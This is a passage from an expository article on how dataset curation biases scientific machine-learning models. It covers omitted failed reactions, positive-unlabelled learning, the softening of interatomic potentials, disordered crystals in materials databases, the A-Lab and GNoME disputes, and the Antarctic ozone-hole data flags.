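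Both training sets included failures, so the experiment tests the effect of how people choose experiments, not the effect of leaving out failures. In all 23 cases where the models disagreed, the one trained on human choices predicted failure, and it was wrong in 16 of them. Leaving out failures would instead have made it predict success too often. The test reactions were chosen at random, which also gave the model trained on random reactions some advantage.

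A follow-up in the laboratory was less one-sided. For two amines, each model predicted successes that the other did not, and the model trained on human choices was right in 16 of 20 cases, compared with 12 of 20 for the model trained on random choices. For six other amines, only the model trained on random choices predicted successes that the other did not, and at least one of these predictions worked for each amine. In a later retrospective, *Rolling the dice again*, Schrier and Norquist claim only that random choice beats human choice, not that it is the best way to build a dataset.

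### Removing failures on purpose

Measuring the effect of missing failures requires removing them from a dataset that contains them. Felix Strieth-Kalthoff, Frank Glorius and colleagues did this in 2022 with reactions from high-throughput experimentation, in which robots run many tiny reactions in parallel and measure every outcome. As Chemistry World reported, removing many of the low-yielding reactions raised the model's error in predicting yields by more than 50%. Restricting the training data to particular combinations of reagents raised the error by 30%. Adding experimental errors to the yields did much less harm, and the model's prediction errors stayed under 10%.

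That order makes sense because random errors in yields partly cancel, with some too high and others too low, while leaving out failures pushes the average up. The result calls into question how chemists usually curate data, since they worry most about noisy measurements.

Boser and colleagues, from the same group, later removed every failure, which they defined as a yield of 20% or less. On 3,955 reactions of one type, the Buchwald–Hartwig coupling, a model trained on all the results had an average error in predicted yield of 4.0 percentage points, compared with 11.1 for one trained only on successes. On a more varied set of 11,328 such reactions, fewer than 29% of which succeeded, removing the failures raised the average error from 7 points to 28.

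Much of that jump is arithmetic. A model trained only on yields above 20% will rarely predict a lower one, so it misses by about 20 points or more whenever a reaction gives nothing. If seven reactions in ten give almost nothing, those misses add about 14 points to the average error. Part of the rise also comes from having less data. The researchers held back some of the successes too, so the models trained on successes alone had only 37% and 22% of the results to learn from. Even so, this is close to the before-and-after comparison needed to attribute a learned value to curation, in this case a consistent tendency to predict that reactions work.

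### When do failures improve a model?

Adding failures may not always help. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) used a language model that reads a reaction's ingredients as text and writes out the product. It had already learned from about 396,000 reactions in US patents, nearly all successful. The researchers wanted to adapt it to predict where a halogen atom attaches to a ring of carbon atoms in a narrow class of reactions.

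Researchers usually adapt a model by fine-tuning it on correct examples, which makes the given answers more likely. This method has no obvious use for a wrong product. Toniato and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, in which the model proposes answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. A second, simpler model, which had learned to tell successful reactions from unsuccessful ones, provided the ratings. The failures influenced the language model only through these ratings.

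They tried both methods with 220 successful reactions and again with 22, using the same 748 failures each time. Each score below is the share of held-out successful reactions for which the model's first answer was the right product, averaged over five random splits of the data.

| Successes in training | Fine-tuning on successes | Reinforcement learning with failures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
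| 220 | 68.5% | 63.2% |

With 22 successes, plain fine-tuning did not improve on the starting model, while reinforcement learning added 3.6 points. With 220, plain fine-tuning did much better than reinforcement learning. Increasing the successes from 22 to 220 helped far more than using the 748 failures, so a laboratory that can get more successes should do that first.

The abstract gives a ratio of 40 or more failures per success, but the numbers in the paper's breakdown come to 34. IBM Research's *How to make AI models more accurate* describes the improvement as over 10%, much more than the 3.6 points in the table. The researchers generated the failures by moving the halogen to the wrong place on the ring, rather than collecting them from a laboratory. This is reasonable for reactions whose right answers are known, but it leaves out what makes a real failure hard to interpret.

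Their other dataset, HiTEA, holds real screening results, with any yield of 1% or less counted as a failure. After an initial round of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the validation data from 61.0% to 64.4% when successes were scarce, and from 87.7% to 89.1% when they were not. On the test data with scarce successes, the right product was among the model's top ten answers 44.1% of the time, up from 42.7%. These gains are small but in the same direction. The method also did not work reliably: on one of the five splits of the halogen data, the rating model was poor, which made the language model worse. Since the two methods differ in more than their use of failures, the experiment supports the method as a whole rather than the use of failures alone.

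### Bigger screens and older notebooks

Another way to collect failures is to run a very large number of reactions. In *Scaling High-Throughput Experimentation Unlocks Robust Reaction-Outcome Prediction* (2025), Sadowski, Sztukiewicz and colleagues reported on 200,000 small-scale reactions of three common types, covering 30,000 products. They say this is more than four times the size of the largest dataset previously disclosed. Their models had an AUC of 70–86%, depending on the type of reaction. AUC, a common score for classifiers, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 50%.

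Chemists with PhD-level training also tried to pick out Suzuki couplings, a standard way of joining two carbon atoms, that would work. When the picks included half of all the working reactions, 87.1% of the model's picks were right, compared with 60.8% of the chemists'. The study measured the benefit of more screening data, including failures, so it doesn't isolate what the failures added.

Companies have records of many failed experiments, but even in these internal records, which aren't written for journals, failures are more likely than successes to go unrecorded. *ReacLLaMA* (Hartgers, Nugmanov and colleagues, 2024) used 2.4 million reactions from the electronic notebooks of Johnson & Johnson's medicinal chemists. The chemists had left the outcome blank for 30% of the reactions. Of those with a recorded outcome, 25% had failed, meaning a yield below 5%. A language model then classified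 the blank ones from their written procedures, and it labeled 42% as failures. On procedures with known outcomes, the model had missed about 15% of failures and misclassified 2% of successes as failures. If it was equally accurate on the blank ones, about 48% of them had failed.

A model trained on the recorded outcomes correctly predicted 93% of later successes but only 55% of later failures. Adding the inferred outcomes raised the share of failures it predicted to 59% and lowered the share of successes to 91%. The AUC fell from 85.5% to 84.9%, which suggests that the extra failures made the model more likely to predict failure but no better at identifying which reactions would fail.

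Screening data is also biased. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?* (2026), which draws on 66,000 screening experiments, warns that they consist mainly of difficult reactions whose first attempts had already failed. Routine reactions that worked the first time never reached the screen, so the standard conditions look worse than they are. Patents are biased the other way, toward reactions that worked. A developer who pools patent and screening data and drops the source labels will recreate the problem of the two energy databases, with yields in place of energies.

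Accurate predictions on screening data also don't guarantee accurate predictions on other data. Bustillo and Rodrigues (2023), in *A focus on the use of real-world datasets for yield prediction*, discuss an algorithm that predicted yields well on screening data but surprisingly badly on a drug company's historical records. More varied screens should help. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Prediction of Buchwald-Hartwig Reactions* (2025) reports much better predictions for unfamiliar reactions after merging published screens with new experiments.

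### Treating the untested as failed

Developers who have no data on failed experiments often invent some. The crudest way is to label untested combinations as failures. Strieth-Kalthoff's team assigned a yield of 0% to random combinations of reagents, and the model's predictions improved. He told Chemistry World that he saw this less as a solution than as a sign of how important negative data is. *Enhancing chemical synthesis* (2024) also uses artificial negatives to compensate for missing low-yield reactions.

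In drug discovery, models predict which compounds act on which proteins. Laboratories have tested fewer than 1% of the possible pairs, and many benchmarks count the untested pairs as inactive. Some of these are active, so a model's score drops when it correctly predicts that they are.

A less obvious distortion flatters the model. Chemists test compounds that look promising, so a tested compound that turns out to be inactive often resembles an active one, while an untested compound picked at random usually doesn't. Suppose that a model rates an active compound above a tested inactive one 70% of the time, and above a random untested one 95% of the time. If nine-tenths of the negatives in the benchmark are untested, its AUC is

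0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%.

A chemist choosing between plausible candidates would get the 70% version. Training on such negatives has a similar effect, because a model can reduce its loss by learning to recognize tested compounds. Benchmark builders could partly avoid this error by using the tens of millions of confirmed inactive results in public archives instead.

### Learning from successes and unknowns

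Positive-unlabelled learning is a more careful approach. It treats the untested cases as a mixture of successes and failures and tries to work out which are which. Boser and colleagues set out the theory. Let *y* = 1 if a reaction works and *s* = 1 if someone has reported it as a success. Assume that every working reaction has the same chance *c* of being reported, whatever its ingredients. Then for a reaction *x*,

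P(*s* = 1 | *x*) = *c* × P(*y* = 1 | *x*).

A model can learn the left-hand side from the data because it only has to separate reported reactions from the rest. Its scores will all be too low by the factor *c*, but they will rank the reactions correctly.

Identifying the likely failures requires a cutoff score. To set it, Boser and colleagues hide some of the known successes among the unlabelled reactions, as "spies", and train the model without their labels. The spies' scores show how the model rates working reactions that nobody has reported. The researchers then choose a cutoff that most of the spies exceed, label everything below it a failure and discard the unlabelled reactions above it. On the smaller Buchwald–Hartwig set, 91% of the reactions labelled as failures had in fact failed, and the method found 66% of the hidden failures.

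Adding these inferred failures to the known successes cut the average error in predicted yield from 11.1 points to 6.8 on that set, closing 61% of the gap to a model trained on all the real results. On the more varied set, the error fell from 28 points to 12, closing 75% of the gap. On a set of Suzuki couplings, the method closed only a third of the gap.

This is impressive for a method that needs no new experiments, but it relies heavily on the assumption that *c* is the same for every successful reaction. Jia and colleagues found that chemists keep returning to favourite ingredients that work no better than others, so the chance of a report varies with *x*. Suppose two kinds of reaction each work half the time, but chemists report 80% of the successes of the popular kind and 10% of the successes of the other. The scores are then 0.40 and 0.05, and the method may well label the unpopular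 kind a failure. Chemists who trust the result will avoid that kind, and it will stay unpopular. Boser and colleagues simulated hidden failures but not this uneven reporting, and their unlabelled reactions came from real screens. The method would probably do worse on the published literature, where they hope to use it.

Materials scientists use the same technique to predict whether a computed crystal can be made, since databases list the crystals that someone has made but not the ones that nobody can make. Even the model's accuracy is uncertain, because if it rates 10% of the unmade crystals as makeable, those ratings could be mistakes or could be correct predictions about crystals that nobody has tried to make. Developers can check how many known materials the model recognizes, but a model that rated every crystal as makeable would get a perfect score on that check.

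Researchers can occasionally recover the missing failures. Moosavi, Chidambaram and colleagues (2019), in *Capturing chemical intuition in synthesis of metal-organic frameworks*, reconstructed a typical series of failed and partly failed attempts that came before a good recipe for one porous material, HKUST-1.

### What if the failure was the chemist's fault?

Many chemists distrust failed experiments because a reaction can fail for reasons unrelated to the chemistry, such as a wet flask or a spoiled reagent. Connor Coley, who works on computer-aided chemistry at MIT, told Chemistry World that it is sometimes difficult to tell setup errors from inherent reactivity. If so, leaving failures out may just be good curation.

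How much mistakes distort what a model learns depends on how they are distributed across reactions. If a reaction works with probability *q* when done properly, and a mistake ruins it with probability *e*, its success rate in the notebook is (1 − *e*)*q*. If *e* is 10% for every reaction, a model trained on the notebook will predict 81% for a reaction that ought to work 90% of the time, but it will still rank reactions correctly. Throwing out all the failures would be worse, because every reaction would then have a recorded success rate of 100% and the model could not learn to rank them.

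The objection is stronger when mistakes affect one option more than another. Suppose a catalyst works 80% of the time when handled correctly, but it reacts with air, and a third of attempts are ruined. It succeeds in 53% of the notebook entries. A sturdier catalyst that works 60% of the time and is ruined in only 5% of attempts succeeds in 57%, so the model will rank it higher. Automation doesn't entirely remove this problem. *Yield Smarter, Not Harder* (2026) notes that tiny errors in dispensing liquids can add a lot of variance to screening results, particularly under marginal conditions.

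Repeating a failed reaction helps show whether the reaction itself doesn't work or a mistake ruined it, but only if the repeat is independent. Suppose half of all proposed reactions would work when done properly, and mistakes ruin a tenth of those. After one failure, there is a 91% chance that the reaction itself doesn't work. A second independent failure raises that to 99%. But if both attempts used the same spoiled bottle, the second adds no evidence, and we would only know that if the batch had been recorded.

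A useful record of a failure therefore needs the source and batch of each reagent, along with the quantities, temperature and time. It also needs details that chemists tend to leave out. Coley mentions the order in which they added the reagents, whether they stirred the mixture and whether they dried the flask in an oven. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* (2026) adds how they purified the reagents and how quickly they changed the temperature. Chemists can easily check the setup by running a reaction known to work alongside the experiment, using the same equipment. If that reaction also fails, the setup is probably at fault.

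Records need to show how a reaction failed, not only that it did. Toniato and colleagues distinguish reactions that give an unexpected product from those in which the intended product simply doesn't appear. They consider the first kind more informative, but a later user can recognize it only if someone identified what formed. Chemists can also lose a product after making it. Hartgers and colleagues suggest that some long procedures in the Johnson & Johnson notebooks ended below the 5% limit because each purification step lost some material. A model trained only on the label "failed" will predict that such a reaction does not work.

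The measured yield matters too, because people draw the line between success and failure in different places. A yield of 10% counts as a success in the Johnson & Johnson notebooks and in Toniato's experiment, but as a failure in Boser's. The Open Reaction Database, which Coley helped to create, gives chemists a standard format for such details, but persuading them to fill it in is harder. Some don't report a failure because it may lead to a project they don't want a rival to finish first, and Mara Graziani, who led the IBM study, says few journals will publish failures anyway.

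## How does the choice of computed structures bias models of materials?

People decide which arrangements of atoms to calculate for a DFT database and which results to keep. Both decisions affect what a model learns, even though the database doesn't depend on chemists' willingness to publish failures.

### Filters on computed data

Barroso-Luque and colleagues used a typical set of filters to select a clean subset of Alexandria, a database of about 4.5 million materials, for fine-tuning their OMat24 models. The table lists their rules, along with two common exclusions, unconverged runs and mixed sites.

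| What the filter removes | Example of a rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unconverged runs | The calculation never settles on an energy | Its energy and forces mean nothing |
| Very large forces | Above 50 eV/Å | Atoms probably overlap, which can ruin a training run |
| High energies | Above 0 eV | Separate atoms would have roughly the same energy or less |
| High stress | Above 80 gigapascals | The crystal is far outside ordinary conditions |
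| Near-duplicates | Steps of one calculation within 10 meV per atom | Repeats add cost but little information |
| Overlap with the test | Any structure type that is also in the test set | A model could score well from memory |
| Mixed site occupancy | Crystals in which different atoms share a site | DFT needs one definite atom in each position |

The limits on force, energy and stress are loose, and a simulation at ordinary temperatures would rarely exceed them. Losing unconverged runs is a less obvious problem. Barroso-Luque and colleagues note that calculations can fail to converge when the atoms are far from equilibrium, the arrangement in which the forces on them balance. The dataset therefore loses mainly unusual arrangements.

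A larger selection happens before any of these filters, when someone decides what to calculate. Most database calculations are relaxations. The software starts from a plausible crystal, calculates the forces on its atoms and moves them toward lower energy until the forces almost vanish. This is a sensible way to find stable structures, but nearly every step it records is close to equilibrium.

### Why relaxation data make a model too soft

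An interatomic potential describes an energy surface, which gives the energy for every possible arrangement of the atoms. Close to equilibrium, the surface behaves like a spring. If *x* is the distance an atom has moved from its resting place, *k* the stiffness and *m* the mass, then

energy = ½*kx*², force = −*kx*, vibration frequency = (1/2π)√(*k*/*m*).

Suppose a model's stiffness is 20% too low. Its energies and forces are then 20% too low at every distance. Vibration frequency is proportional to the square root of stiffness, and √0.8 is about 0.894, so the model's atoms vibrate about 11% too slowly. Researchers call this error "softening".

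Relaxation data do little to correct a model that underestimates stiffness. Suppose the true stiffness is 10 eV/Å² and the model's is 8. The force on an atom 0.01 Å from rest is 0.1 eV/Å, and the model's error is only 0.02 eV/Å. At 0.3 Å from rest, the error would be 0.6 eV/Å and the squared error 900 times larger, but relaxations contain few such structures, so the problem can persist. One likely reason the stiffness is too low rather than too high is that when a model's uncertainty about a force is high, it tends to predict something close to the average force in its training data, which is near zero.

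Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, tested three potentials trained on relaxations from the Materials Project: M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0. All three were too soft in every test:

- They underestimated the energy needed to create most of 147 crystal surfaces and about 130 defects, such as missing atoms.
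- For more than 90% of 229 compounds, the highest vibration frequency was too low.
- They underestimated most of the energy barriers that magnesium ions must cross to move through a crystal. The average error was 0.30 eV for MACE-MP-0, 0.39 eV for CHGNet and 0.49 eV for M3GNet.

The barrier errors matter most in practice because the ion hopping rate depends exponentially on the barrier. At room temperature, a barrier that is 0.30 eV too low makes hops about 100,000 times too frequent. Someone who screened battery materials with such a model would classify far too many materials as good conductors.

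Deng and colleagues also simulated 1,000 compounds at 1,000 kelvin, took ten structures from each simulation and plotted the models' forces against DFT forces. A slope of 1 would mean no softening. For each model, the slope was below 1 for more than 90% of the compounds. The bias toward weak forces is therefore consistent enough to count as a learned value.

### How much can one data point correct?

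If a model's forces are all too small by the same proportion, multiplying its energy by a single number corrects them. Deng and colleagues tried this with CHGNet on a lithium compound, Li₂B₃PO₈. They fitted the multiplier to one high-energy structure and left the rest of the model unchanged. On 100 other structures of the compound, the slope rose from 0.859 to 0.965, and the average force error fell from 0.190 to 0.166 eV/Å. Fine-tuning the whole model on ten structures reduced the error to 0.125 eV/Å.

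The single data point removed most of the softening but only an eighth of the force error. The multiplier also isn't a general fix, because it came from the same compound as the test and the slope varies between compounds. The experiment does show that part of these models' error has a simple form, which explains why a little fine-tuning often helps them so much.

### Adding structures far from equilibrium

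OMat24 tries to prevent softening by changing the data. It starts from relaxed Alexandria crystals and disturbs them in three ways. It moves the atoms in some at random, typically by about half an ångström along each axis. It heats others to 1,000 or 3,000 kelvin in short simulations, and gives others smaller random shifts before relaxing them again. The resulting 118 million structures have a much wider range of forces than the Materials Project's relaxations.

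Barroso-Luque and colleagues then compared softening in energies, forces and vibration frequencies across models trained on different data. Models trained only on OMat24 showed the least softening on all three measures, whatever their design. But the highest-scoring models on the Matbench Discovery ranking were then fine-tuned on relaxations to match the ranking's DFT settings, and this brought some of the softening back. The eSEN model showed no softening in its vibration frequencies after training on OMat24 alone, but after fine-tuning it showed more than a version trained only on Materials Project relaxations.

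This is good evidence that the choice of structures causes softening. OMat24 is also much bigger than the older datasets, which could explain the first result but not easily the second, because fine-tuning added data and the softening still returned. Softening also depends on the model. Deng and colleagues found less of it in MACE-MP-0 than in CHGNet, although both had learned from the same 1.58 million structures. MACE-MP-0 has about 11 times as many parameters.

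OMat24 leaves out surfaces, defects and the moments when bonds break, but Barroso-Luque and colleagues cite tests in which models trained on it predicted defects and surfaces well. Datasets also contain few structures with atoms very close together, and filters on large forces remove more of them. Zheng and Fung (2026), in *Improving Reliability of Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials with Physics-Informed Pretraining*, plotted the energy that two models predicted for pairs of atoms in silica. Below about 1 Å, where real atoms repel each other strongly, the curves made no physical sense. The lack of such structures in the data can do harm because a model that hasn't learned to keep atoms apart may bring them that close in a simulation.

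To address this, Zheng and Fung trained models first on energies from a simple formula with built-in repulsion, then on DFT data. Accuracy and simulation stability improved for all three model designs they tried.

### When a soft model chooses its own training data

To fine-tune a potential for a new material, developers often run a simulation with an existing potential, take snapshots and recalculate them with DFT. The recalculation corrects the energies, but the structures still come from the soft potential's simulation.

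Wong and Yang (2026), in *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect in a liquid of choline chloride and citric acid with dissolved cobalt and lithium. They started from a version of MACE-MP-0 trained only on solid crystals. In one procedure, the original model generated all the snapshots in five separate simulations. In the other, they fine-tuned the model after each stage of a single simulation and used the improved model to generate the next snapshots. Both procedures produced 50 structures from the same amount of simulated time.

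| Model | Structures used for fine-tuning | Energy error (meV/atom) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 21.2 |
| Original model chose all structures | 10 | 10.3 |
| Original model chose all structures | 50 | 10.2 |
| Fine-tuned after each stage | 10 | 10.1 |
| Fine-tuned after each stage | 21 | 6.0 |
| Fine-tuned after each stage | 50 | 5.8 |

When the original model chose the structures, increasing their number from 10 to 50 barely improved the energies. Simulations with the resulting models also produced chemical reactions that don't happen in the real liquid. After one round of fine-tuning, the improved model reached arrangements that the original never had, and training on those reduced the error further. Force errors were about the same under both procedures.

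Deng and colleagues' success with one data point doesn't contradict this, because they took their structures from a simulation driven by DFT itself. Wong and Yang studied only one liquid and tested energies on 22 structures. Their second procedure also followed a single simulation for longer, which may have helped it reach new arrangements. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the practical advice to fine-tune early and then generate more data with the improved model is easy to follow.

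### Energy above the convex hull

Softening affects how energy changes as atoms move. To predict whether a compound can exist, researchers compare its energy with those of competing compounds. On a graph of formation energy against composition for all the known compounds of two elements, straight lines join the lowest points so that no compound lies below them. This boundary is the convex hull. A compound on the hull is stable at absolute zero. A compound above it could lower its energy by separating into the compounds at the two ends of the line beneath it. Its energy above the hull is its vertical distance from that line.

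In the earlier example, A₃B was 10 meV above the hull at a formation energy of −190 meV per atom, because a mixture of AB and pure A had a lower energy. If nobody has calculated AB, A₃B is compared only with the pure elements, whose formation energy is zero, and it appears stable by 190 meV. A missing compound can make others look more stable but never less, so the errors caused by gaps in a database don't cancel out.

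### Models that have seen only stable crystals

The choice of training data causes a related problem when a model predicts the energies themselves. Experimental databases contain crystals that someone has made, which are mostly stable, but a search for new materials has to rule out huge numbers of unstable candidates. Deng and colleagues recount tests of this mismatch by Pandey and colleagues (2021) and by Bartel. A neural network called CGCNN, trained only on experimentally known stable crystals, had six times its usual average error on hypothetical crystals from the Materials Project. Even if its usual error were only 20 meV per atom, its error on the hypothetical crystals would be 120 meV per atom, far more than the margin that decides whether many compounds are stable.

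A model trained only on low-energy crystals has no examples of what makes a crystal unstable, much as chemistry models lack examples of failures. Developers of computed datasets can fix this more easily than chemists can, because they can calculate as many unstable crystals as their computing resources allow.

Newer models trained on millions of such crystals do much better. In Barroso-Luque and colleagues' tests, the best version of eSEN correctly identified 92% of the stable materials on the Matbench Discovery ranking and misclassified 1.3% of the unstable ones as stable. About 15% of the materials in that test were stable, so 93% of those it classified as stable really were. In a search where only 1 candidate in 100 is stable, the same error rates would reduce that figure to 42%. The models trained on OMat24 also still made larger errors on types of structure they hadn't seen than on new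 combinations of elements.

These scores measure agreement with a hull built from DFT calculations. They can't reveal a kind of material missing from both the training data and the hull.

### Atoms that share a site

Disordered crystals are missing in this way. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride can form a mixed crystal in which each metal position holds either sodium or potassium, more or less at random. A crystallographer records this by giving each metal position a fractional occupancy, such as half sodium and half potassium. A standard DFT calculation can't place half an atom, so it needs an ordered version in which every position holds a specific element.

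Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, found that 47% of the about 220,000 entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main archive of measured crystals, are disordered in some way. The Materials Project started from ordered ICSD entries. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, state that the Materials Project contains no crystals in which different elements share a site.

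Leaving disordered compounds out of the database produces false discoveries. When a search generates an ordered version of a known disordered compound, it finds no match and reports the ordered version as new. The disordered compound is also missing from the convex hull used to judge stability, so the search doesn't check whether it is more stable than the ordered version.

The hull also leaves out temperature, which favors disorder. If two elements mix equally on a site, randomness lowers the free energy, the quantity that decides stability above absolute zero, by *k*ᴮ*T* ln 2 per site, where *k*ᴮ is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature in kelvin. At 1,000°C this is 76 meV. If half the atoms are on such sites, the reduction is 38 meV per atom, so an ordered structure 20 meV per atom lower in energy would still be less stable than the disordered one. Cooling the crystal could make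 the ordered structure more stable, but by then the atoms may move too slowly to rearrange.

### The A-Lab dispute

A robotic laboratory at Berkeley called the A-Lab tested some of these predictions. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The Materials Project labelled the targets "theoretical", meaning that the ICSD didn't contain them.

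Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the materials were new. They judged that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered versions of the predicted ordered compounds. Others were previously reported compounds or samples that the software had misidentified. An X-ray pattern can often reveal order, because an ordered crystal produces extra lines. They argued that when only order distinguishes a new material from a known one, the discoverers have to prove that the order is real.

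In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues replied that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They checked the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes; the other four were inconclusive. They also dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

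The two sides no longer disagree about whether the A-Lab's original claim of novelty stands. Their remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as a success, because the corrected count includes partly disordered versions of a target. That may be reasonable when testing whether a robot can make a given composition, but it would be a mistake to use the 36 successes as training data showing that the predicted ordered structures exist.

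### Critiques of GNoME

Google DeepMind's GNoME project, which added about 381,000 crystals to the convex hull, faces the same objection on a larger scale. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found little evidence of compounds that were all three of new, credible and useful. Jakob and colleagues report that a check of ten randomly chosen GNoME crystals found related ICSD structures suggesting that the predicted order was artificial in all ten. Ten is a small sample, but if the true share across GNoME were below 74%, the chance of finding this in all ten would be less than 5%.

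Jakob and colleagues tried to estimate the share of disordered materials, in which different elements share a site, across whole databases. They trained a classifier on ICSD entries to predict disorder from a formula alone, and it was right 90% of the time on entries it hadn't seen. It predicted disorder for 39–47% of the Materials Project's compositions that have no ICSD match, and for 80–84% of GNoME's.

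They give two reasons for the higher figure. GNoME's crystals tend to contain more elements, which makes two similar elements more likely to share a site. The project also looked for compositions missing from existing databases. Because those databases held the known ordered compounds but not the disordered ones, this steered the search towards compositions prone to disorder.

The estimate is less certain than the 90% accuracy suggests, because GNoME's compositions are unlike those the classifier was trained on. In a small outside check, the classifier flagged 16 of the 23 A-Lab materials with known disordered versions and 9 of Cheetham and Seshadri's 10 crystals. Jakob and colleagues also defend the databases, pointing out that an ordered structure can still give a rough idea of a disordered material's properties. Two of GNoME's developers, Amil Merchant and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, co-wrote the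 A-Lab correction, which doesn't address these criticisms of GNoME.

A model that generates crystals can make the same mistake. To demonstrate one such model, MatterGen, its developers synthesized a compound it had proposed, containing tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and found that the two metals shared sites in the crystal. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026), a review, cites a later analysis that identified the product as a member of a known family of disordered compounds.

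### A test with 34 predicted compounds

Settling how often databases' predictions come true requires experiments, not just arguments about individual databases. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 three-element compounds that at least one of three databases listed as stable or nearly stable. They melted the elements together with an electric arc and identified the products with X-rays.

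Eight targets formed either the predicted structure or another ordered structure of the same composition. Ten formed disordered versions of the prediction, although in three of those cases the researchers couldn't rule out the ordered structure using X-rays. Most of the rest separated into several compounds or gave patterns that the researchers couldn't identify. Three of the eight had already appeared in the literature, which the researchers discovered only after making them. One of those three was in the ICSD, though the Materials Project had labelled it "theoretical". By the strictest count, the 34 attempts produced three new compounds.

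Jakob's classifier would have been a useful guide. It gave 14 of the targets a more than 50% chance of disorder, and none of them formed as predicted. Di Gianluca and colleagues also looked at 11 targets that the classifier gave a less than 20% chance of disorder, that lay below the hull in one database, and whose atoms would return to their places after a small push. Eight of those 11 formed as predicted, compared with none of the other 23. They chose these criteria after seeing the results, so the criteria need to be tested on new compounds. Melting at high temperature also favors disorder, so a gentler method might have produced more of the ordered structures.

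The databases were also often inconsistent with one another. Of 31 targets that appeared in more than one database, 14 were listed as stable in one and unstable in another. For two platinum compounds, the values differed by about 100 meV per atom.

Better selection can produce much better results. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier project by Gautier and colleagues in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed. Gautier's group searched a single well-understood family of compounds and did its own calculations of the compounds competing with each target. Its six purest products lay at least 130 meV per atom below the hull, about five times the typical margin of the eight that formed in the later study. But another group that calculated its own competing compounds made none of its 15 targets, so careful calculation alone doesn't guarantee success.

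### Teaching models about disorder

Some newer models can represent shared sites directly. *Dis-GEN* (2025) describes a generator trained on measured ICSD structures, including disordered ones. *EP-Flow* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) predicts disorder from a chemical formula, without needing training data that label which sites are shared. The model fills in a table with a row for each site and a column for each element. A site that is half sodium and half potassium gets 0.5 in the sodium and potassium columns, and each column must add up to that element's amount in the formula.

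Another approach still uses calculations on ordered structures but compares many of them. *Agentic Global Optimization of Site-Disordered Crystalline Materials* (2026) presents a search for the lowest-energy arrangement of atoms on a given set of sites. If one arrangement has clearly the lowest energy, the crystal will probably be ordered at low temperatures, but if many have nearly the same energy, it will probably be disordered.

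Data on disorder remain scarce outside the ICSD, and Jakob and colleagues suggest generating more with interatomic potentials, but softening could distort the new data. When Deng and colleagues mixed calcium and magnesium on the metal sites of an oxide, all three potentials underestimated the mixing energy. A soft potential would predict that the elements mix at too low a temperature, and a model trained on its results would predict too much disorder instead of too little.

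## Do cleaned datasets teach models to ignore anomalies?

The Antarctic ozone hole is the usual example of an anomaly hidden by data cleaning, although the people who ran the NASA software involved give a different account from the popular one. In the popular version, a NASA satellite recorded the hole for years, but the software deleted the low readings as errors, and British scientists with an old instrument on the ground found the hole first.

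### What the software did with low ozone

Scientists measure the ozone overhead in Dobson units (DU); 300 DU of ozone would form a layer 3 millimetres thick at standard temperature and pressure. In May 1985, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported a steep springtime fall in ozone over Halley, a British station in Antarctica. Models had suggested that total ozone would change little for at least another decade. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been in orbit since 1978, so people wondered why NASA hadn't reported the fall first.

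The mathematician Friedrich Pukelsheim kept hearing that statistical software had suppressed the low ozone readings over Antarctica, so he asked NASA. His *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990) printed the reply from Richard McPeters, who headed the agency's ozone processing team. The satellite's mapping instrument made about 50 million measurements a year. Software flagged any value below 180 Dobson units as possibly wrong, because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983, but it didn't delete anything. The team noticed a sudden increase in flags when it processed the October 1983 data in mid-1984. McPeters blamed the myth on a colleague who hadn't been directly involved in the processing and gave a wrong answer in a television interview.

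The flag did have consequences. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, explain that the software calculated ozone amounts using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. These profiles covered 200 to 650 DU, and the software couldn't reliably process readings far outside that range. It therefore rejected a large share of the Antarctic data until the team extended the profiles to lower ozone amounts. The popular version is right that the software set the low values aside, but wrong that it destroyed them and that nobody at NASA noticed.

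A second dataset caused much of the delay. The team compared its readings with data from a ground station at the South Pole, which wrongly reported about 300 DU because it had measured at the wrong wavelengths. In October 1984 the station sent new data that agreed with the satellite, and in December the team submitted a summary for a conference the following August. Farman's paper came out in between. Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, blames poor communication between research groups more than trust in algorithms. Jonathan Shanklin, one of Farman's co-authors, had written to NASA about the low values in October 1983, but his letter went to a centre that didn't manage the satellite instruments.

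Farman was less forgiving in an interview that a reader quotes below Schmidt's post. He said that NASA was flagging about 70% of that October's data and that no one was looking at it. Bhartia and McPeters say the team found the problem within hours of processing the data. Both sides agree that the readings survived, so NASA could recover them. A developer who trained a model on only the unflagged values would have given it almost no trace of the ozone hole.

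### What 67,000 recipes taught the models

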